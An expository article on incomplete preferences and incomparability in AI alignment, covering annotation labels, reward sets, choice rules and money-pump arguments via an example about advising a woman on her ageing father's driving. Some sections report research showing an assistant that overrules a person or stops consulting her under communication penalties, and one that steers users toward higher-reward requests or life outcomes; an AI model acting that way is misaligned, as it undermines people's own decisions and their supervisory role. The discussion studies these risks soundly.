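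The researchers' algorithm, LEOPARD, uses this loss to combine comparisons with demonstrations. It ranks good demonstrations above the agent's own attempts and bad demonstrations below them. With limited simulated feedback on four standard control tasks, it outperformed earlier ways of combining comparisons with demonstrations.

LEOPARD still learns a single score, though, so its reward can't represent incomparability. The loss also doesn't distinguish a pair that someone tried and failed to rank from a pair that nobody was asked to rank.

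*Beyond Pairs* (2026) trains language models on partial orders, without a separate reward model. It sorts the outputs for a prompt into classes, treats the outputs within a class as tied, and compares only outputs from different classes. If the classes run from best to worst, they can't represent the woman's judgments, because B would have to share a class with both A and A+, and A+ belongs in a higher class than A.

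### When forced choices look like mistakes

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (December 2025) argued for changing the labels themselves in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They showed that forced choices can make a rational person appear to make mistakes.

Suppose the woman has to choose every time. She settles each choice with a weight on practicality that varies around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A+ beats A at any positive weight, so she always picks it. It beats B only when the weight is above 0.476, which happens about 59% of the time. In both comparisons, the average lead of A+ is 0.1. More generally,

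P(first chosen) ≈ Φ(average lead / (0.1 × |x₁ − x₂|))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The more her two objectives conflict, the more random her choices look. Repeated small-improvement tests could detect this pattern, which Bradley-Terry can't reproduce.

The researchers connect this to a game in which an AI assistant can act on its own, do nothing or let a person decide. They prove that if the assistant has a single exact estimate of the person's utility and assigns some probability to her choosing wrongly, letting her decide is never its best option. Forced choices could therefore lead an assistant to overrule someone who had made no mistakes. The researchers propose letting the person report that she cannot rank two options. The assistant then receives a vector of payoffs, one for each of her utility functions, and if she is rational, no other action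 dominates letting her decide.

This guarantee is limited because, with vector payoffs, other actions may also be undominated. In their game, a person who can't rank the assistant's proposal against the status quo keeps the status quo. If the status quo is B and the proposal is A, letting her decide yields (1, 3) and imposing A yields (3, 1). Neither dominates, so the rule allows the assistant to impose A. An assistant might also learn her varying weight from forced choices, since the formula predicts a recognisable pattern. The argument is a good reason to collect the fourth label, but it doesn't establish Benavoli and colleagues' claim that current alignment methods are "flawed from the start".

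### Sets and distributions of rewards

A system could keep several reward functions instead of learning objectives. For example, it could keep one for each weight on practicality that the woman accepts. It could then rank two outputs only when all the functions agree, or it could assign each function a probability.

| Representation | A+ against A | A+ against B |
|---|---|---|
| One weight, 0.5 | A+ leads by 0.10 | A+ leads by 0.10 |
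| Set of weights from 0.3 to 0.7 | A+ is better | Unranked |
| Equal probability on all those weights | A+ is better with probability 100% | A+ is better with probability 56% |

The set is equivalent to a vector reward. If two outputs rank the same way at 0.3 and at 0.7, they rank the same way at every weight in between, so a vector of the scores at those two weights is enough to represent the set. This vector ranks more pairs than a vector of raw practicality and gentleness scores would, because it excludes weights that the woman rejects.

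A distribution holds more information but needs an extra rule to leave any pair unranked. Averaging over the weights turns it back into a single score, which puts A+ above B. The system could instead rank a pair only when the functions that agree on its order have a combined probability of at least 95%. That would leave A+ and B unranked, but the resulting ranking might not be transitive. If x beats y with probability 95% and y beats z with probability 95%, the probability that x beats z could be as low as 90%, which is below the threshold.

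A set also needs a rule if the system has to pick one output. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) discusses *minimax regret*, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best alternative. Between A+ and B, the worst shortfall is 0.74 for A+ (at a weight of 0.3) and 0.94 for B (at a weight of 0.7), so the rule picks A+. A small correction therefore settles a choice that the woman could not make. The paper objects that the rule compares shortfalls under different reward functions, which makes sense only if those functions share a scale.

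### Uncertainty about one score

A distribution over rewards can also represent uncertainty about a single true score. Suppose a reward model estimates that A and B each score 2, with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates don't show which is better, but the true scores are either equal or one is higher. More data would narrow the estimates and might reveal which is the case. But if the woman's judgments are (3, 1) and (1, 3), there is no ranking to find, even if a system estimates those scores exactly.

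The two states also lead to different choices. A system that maximises average reward will pick A+ over B if its estimate for A+ is even slightly higher, however wide the uncertainty, but the small improvement isn't enough to decide the choice for the woman.

Giving each output its own range causes a further error. Suppose the model estimates A at 2 and A+ at 2.1, each with an independent standard deviation of 1. It will then predict that A+ beats A only 53% of the time, although A+ is the same text with a flaw removed. This happens because separate ranges leave out the fact that whatever makes A's score uncertain affects A+ equally. A distribution over whole reward functions captures this shared uncertainty, so A+ beats A with certainty in the table above.

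A system can also be uncertain about a vector. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two utility functions who could keep both options when neither scored higher on both functions. A statistical method called a Gaussian process recovered the shapes of the two functions from 100 choices, with a margin of uncertainty around each. More choices would shrink those margins, but the two functions would still rank some options differently.

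### Testing the idea on language-model outputs

Ordinary preference data lack the labels that a four-answer model needs. The annotation guide for *Aya Model* (2024), a multilingual language model, tells annotators to use tie labels "only if you really can't decide". The two tie labels are "Both good" and "Both bad", so an annotator who can't choose between two answers has to call both good or both bad.

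*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) also tested how well language models reason about partial orders. It gave models comparisons among 100 items and asked about pairs whose order those comparisons might or might not determine. Models sometimes called a pair undetermined when the comparisons did determine it. But a pair can be undetermined simply because nobody compared the two items, so the test doesn't show whether a model can recognise a pair that a person couldn't rank.

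Researchers could test this directly by having the same raters choose among all four answers on many pairs of outputs. They could then fit both the multi-objective model and Bianconi's convex alternative to each rater's labels and compare their predictions on new pairs. The most useful pairs would have outputs with nearly equal totals. In some pairs the outputs would be almost identical, and in others they would be strong in opposite ways. The convex model predicts the same rate of "cannot be ranked" for both kinds of pair, while the multi-objective model predicts a much higher rate for the second kind.

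## What a system could do with an incomparable pair

A reward model can learn which pairs people cannot rank only if the annotation form lets them report it.

### A button for pairs that people cannot rank

The button for incomparable pairs needs plain wording, such as "each is better in a different way, and I can't say which matters more". The label for a tie could read "I'd take either, and a small improvement would decide it". The form should ask separately whether each output is acceptable, because a rater may reject both and still be unable to rank them. It should also have an option for raters who don't know enough to judge, such as those who can't check a claim about driving law.

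Wang doubts that such a button would work. He thinks people would need to do rigorous conceptual work to distinguish incomparability from uncertainty and indifference, and that a small panel of experts would not represent the public. Nielsen and Rigotti's results are more encouraging, because their untrained participants almost never said "don't know" when they compared a gamble with itself. But texts are more complicated than gambles, so a developer would have to test the button's wording.

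The button also means the developer must collect more comparisons. If raters decline to rank 10% of pairs, a project that needs 33,000 winners must collect about 36,700 answers. Discarding the declined answers can also distort the scores. Suppose 100 raters compare outputs A and B, and 30 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 cannot rank them. A developer who drops the 60 will fit a score difference of ln(30/10), or about 1.10, as if three in four raters favoured A. If those 60 had had to choose and had picked at random, A would have won by about 60 to 40, a difference of about 0.41. The new label is therefore useful only if the developer trains on it, for example with a four-answer model like Drago and colleagues'.

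Some raters might mark pairs as incomparable to avoid work, especially if they earn the same for every answer. The form could then ask them which output is more practical and which is gentler, so that marking a pair incomparable is no quicker than choosing. Their replies would also show what the conflict is, which the label alone does not. The system could also plant pairs made up of an output A and its corrected version A+. A careful reader should be able to rank these, so a rater who often calls them incomparable is probably skipping.

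### Why an optimising agent finds no choice hard

Wang argues more broadly that agents designed as optimisers cannot recognise a hard choice. A weighted total, like any single score, ranks every pair, while the Pareto ordering leaves equal and easy pairs unranked along with the hard ones. No later step in the usual methods separates these cases. An agent's hesitation doesn't identify hard choices either, since the agent may give two options the same probability because they are equally good, because it lacks information or because nobody could rank them.

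Wang also argues that behaviour alone, including preference data, can never clearly distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty. This is true of a single forced choice, as an earlier section explained, but the general claim seems too strong. Repeated small-improvement tests can provide evidence of incomparability, although developers rarely run them.

A chatbot can tell the woman with the ageing father that her choice is hard. Wang responds that the chatbot is predicting what people would write, not weighing objectives of its own. This distinction matters for an agent that acts on her behalf, but less for a chatbot that gives advice, because the chatbot could decide when to offer two answers if it accurately predicted which pairs people find hard.

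The problem would remain even if people agreed about values. Wang imagines experts who are certain which values matter and certain that no exact weighting of them is correct. A system with exact weights would misrepresent these experts, even though they have no disagreement or doubt to resolve.

His tentative remedy is a panel of reward models with slightly different weights, which ranks two options only when all the models rank them the same way. This is the set of rewards described in the previous section, so his impossibility claim applies to the usual designs but not to every possible machine. The panel would also need to ignore score differences below a minimum size. Two near-identical drafts will rarely get exactly equal scores, and if the models rank them differently because of tiny differences, the panel will classify a trivial choice as hard.

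### Asking the woman or showing her both

A system that has recognised that the woman cannot rank A+ against B could first look for a better third answer. A writer can often combine two texts, whereas Sartre's student could not both leave and stay. An output that scored 2.6 on both practicality and gentleness would beat A+ and B at every weight she accepts.

If it finds no such answer, the system can ask her. Asking helps most when it brings out a missing fact, such as how her father reacted the last time someone criticised his driving. If she has all the facts and still cannot choose, asking which answer she prefers only hands the hard choice back to her. The philosopher Ruth Chang recommends doing this, and Wang quotes her as writing that a machine facing a hard choice should "halt its processing and await human input". Wang objects that this would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car,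 which might face many such choices on one journey and have no time to wait.

The wording of the question may also determine her answer. "Do you want to be honest with him?" could draw her towards A+, and "Do you want to spare his feelings?" towards B. Sher and McKenzie (*Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, 2022) point out that the usual rule against being swayed by wording presupposes complete preferences. She may therefore be swayed without being irrational, which gives whoever writes the question considerable influence over her.

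Penalising communication can lead a system not to consult people at all. Benavoli and colleagues analysed a version of their assistance game in which communication carries a penalty and the person has a single utility function. In this version, an assistant that is certain of that function always acts without consulting her, even if she never makes mistakes. They advise people who want to keep their supervisory role not to penalise communication.

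Showing the user both answers takes only a little extra reading time, but the answer she reads first may have an advantage, and the approach becomes impractical with dozens of outputs. It also doesn't work when an agent has to act, since the agent can draft two emails to the user's father but should send only one.

### Choosing an output that nothing beats

The system could choose any output that no other output beats. Given A, A+ and B, this rule excludes A, because A+ beats it, and permits either A+ or B. Incomparability therefore doesn't make rational choice impossible. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) likewise concludes that small-improvement examples need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

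However, the rule can permit mediocre compromises. Suppose output G is meant to be both candid and gentle but is not very candid or very gentle, and scores 1.8 on each quality.

| Weight on practicality | A+ | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.66 | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 0.7 | 2.54 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

G beats A+ at a weight of 0.3 and B at 0.7, so neither beats G at every weight, and the rule permits G. But G is not the best of the three at any weight, so a stricter rule that Benavoli and colleagues also describe excludes it. That rule permits only options that are best under at least one of the person's utility functions.

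Missing comparisons can also lead the simple rule to permit poor outputs. Suppose the woman finds a paraphrase of A exactly as good as A but has not formed a view on how it compares with A+. Nothing beats the paraphrase directly, so the rule permits it. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposes a rule called Strong Maximality, which removes every beaten option and then any option that the person finds equal to one already removed. This rule would remove A and then the paraphrase.

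### Choosing at random

These rules still leave the system with both A+ and B as options. Picking one at random is fast and takes little computation. Wang considers this entirely appropriate for choosing a holiday but often unsuitable for a choice like the one Sartre's student faced. He adds that randomising partly releases an agent from accountability, because the result no longer depends on the agent's internal state.

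The developer must also decide what to randomise over. If the system has written nine candid answers and one gentle one, a uniform draw will pick a candid one 90% of the time. Drawing an approach first and then an answer within it would avoid this, but someone would have to decide what counts as a different approach.

Randomising also complicates the principle that any unbeaten option is acceptable. Suppose two assistants toss one coin to decide which of them gives candid advice and which gives gentle advice. The first assistant proofreads its text (marked +) and the second does not. If the coin lands heads, the woman gets A+ from the first and B from the second. If it lands tails, she gets B+ from the first and A from the second. She cannot rank the two texts in either case.

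A principle called Statewise Maximality therefore permits her to use either assistant, since neither can give her an answer she likes less than the other's. Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer the proofreader, who offers the same even chances of two better texts. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend Stochastic Dominance in such cases. On their view, a developer who randomises between approaches still has to compare the whole lottery with the alternatives.

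### Following the norms of a role

A rule tied to the system's role would be more predictable than a coin toss. A road-safety service might always lead with candid advice, and a helpline for carers with gentle advice. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that norms of this sort should replace preferences as the target of alignment. Each AI system would follow standards that its stakeholders negotiate to suit its social role. A general-purpose chatbot would aim at the ideal of a good assistant.

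In one model of human decisions, a person evaluates the options on each value separately, works out how the values trade off in that context, and then decides. The second stage can leave some options unranked. Within a narrow task, however, people are usually willing to settle the trade-offs, so a single reward may be adequate.

A general assistant with a different reward for each task can still favour some requests over others. Suppose it gets 9 points for a typical shopping list and 6 for advice about a difficult conversation. If it maximises its total over time, it has an incentive to steer its user towards shopping lists. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant complete preferences within any fixed sequence of tasks but none between different sequences. It would then try to do each task well without favouring some requests over others. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows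 how to engineer this at scale.

Wang replies that role-specific norms can themselves make options incomparable. For example, a good assistant should be both honest and considerate, but honesty favours A+ and consideration favours B. More specific norms could decide between them by putting road safety first, but then someone has made the trade-off in advance.

His example is organ allocation. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. Wider sharing gives sicker patients a better chance wherever they live, but it requires longer transport, which can damage the organ. Once a policy's parameters are fixed, it produces a single ranking of patients for each liver. Choosing among the policies is still hard because some reduce deaths and others reduce regional inequality, and the researchers left that choice to policymakers.

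A role norm likewise moves the hard choice to the people who write the norm. They may have more time and legitimacy than a system answering one message, but they know nothing about this father and daughter.

Wang also considers letting an agent resolve hard choices by revising its own priorities, as people sometimes do. He knows of no technology that does this as autonomously as people do. If one existed, the agent's new objectives might conflict with its users', and people may want to make some trade-offs themselves.

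### A money pump for incomplete preferences

An agent that leaves options unranked may be open to exploitation. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) begins with a simple case. Suppose the woman has A+, and a trader offers to swap it for B and then B for A. She cannot rank B against A+ or A, so her preferences permit both swaps. If she makes them, she ends up with A when she could have kept A+.

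She does not have to accept, so the trader cannot count on a profit. Gustafsson argues that she should refuse the first swap as a precaution, because it could leave her worse off and cannot lead to anything she prefers. He then shows that a trader can exploit this kind of caution. Let A++ be a version of A she prefers to A+, and B− a slightly flawed version of B. She cannot rank any version of A against any version of B. She starts with A++ and knows she will get up to four offers, which will stop once she accepts one.

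| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She gets A+ | She goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | She gets A | She goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | She gets B | She goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | She gets B− | She keeps A++ |

She reasons backwards:

1. At offer 4 she cannot rank B− against A++, so she might end up with either.
2. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks B−, which is worse than B, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to B. Caution tells her to accept B.
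3. At offer 2 she is in effect choosing between A and B, so she might end up with either.
4. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks A, which is worse than A+, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to A+. Caution tells her to accept A+.

She takes A+, although she could have kept A++ by refusing everything.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, answers with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. By offer 4 the woman has turned down B, so she refuses B− and keeps A++. She also refuses A at offer 2, because she has turned down A+. Refusing offer 1 can now lead only to B or A++, neither of which is worse than A+, so caution no longer gives her a reason to accept.

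The policy never requires her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she plans ahead. Suppose the policy ruled out one of two remaining options because it was worse than something she had given up. If the other option were even worse, then by transitivity both would be worse than what she gave up, and planning ahead would have kept her from continuing to that point.

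Gustafsson's argument relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the options still available should guide a choice, so options given up earlier should not count. In a reply to Thornley, Gustafsson says that the chooser has no reason at the later choice to rule out the inferior version, since no remaining option is better.

This is a reasonable objection to treating the policy as a requirement of rationality, but less of an obstacle to using it. Her preferences leave the later choice open, so she needs some way to make it, and a tie-breaker that prevents losses is better than flipping a coin. A developer can program a system to record the options it has refused.

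In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns the idea into a formal rule for choosing among plans. The agent may pick any plan that is acceptable now, unless another plan that is acceptable now beat it at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent that plans ahead with this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and extends the result to uncertain events. Petersen was responding to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that incomplete preferences lead agents into such losses.

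### When the system must give one answer

In most conversations, the system still has to send a single answer. A reader who sees only that answer cannot tell whether the system preferred it or picked it arbitrarily. Wentworth argues in the discussion of Petersen's post that once an agent has settled on a plan, it behaves as though its preferences were complete.

Petersen replies that one choice does not reveal a preference. Suppose the agent prefers A+ to A. Offered A, A+ and B, it may pick B today and A+ tomorrow, so it has no fixed preference for B. Nor is it indifferent between A+ and B, because then it would always choose B over A, yet it may pick A when those are the only two options. If unforeseen options appear, the agent's earlier choices can begin to determine later ones, but Petersen proves a limit on this effect that depends on how many options are mutually incomparable.

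The distinction can also change which outcomes a system pursues. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system with complete preferences may steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they have formed their own preferences. If the system leaves those outcomes unranked, it has no such reason to steer people.

For a chatbot, the difference matters when someone makes a small correction. Suppose the chatbot writes A+ and B equally often before training, and A+ scores 0.1 higher than B when practicality and gentleness have equal weight. If the penalty for drifting from the original model has a strength of 0.1, reward-based training multiplies the odds of A+ against B by e, so A+ rises to about 73% of the responses that are either A+ or B. A system that treated the pair as incomparable could learn to write A+ instead of A and still give candid and gentle advice equally often.
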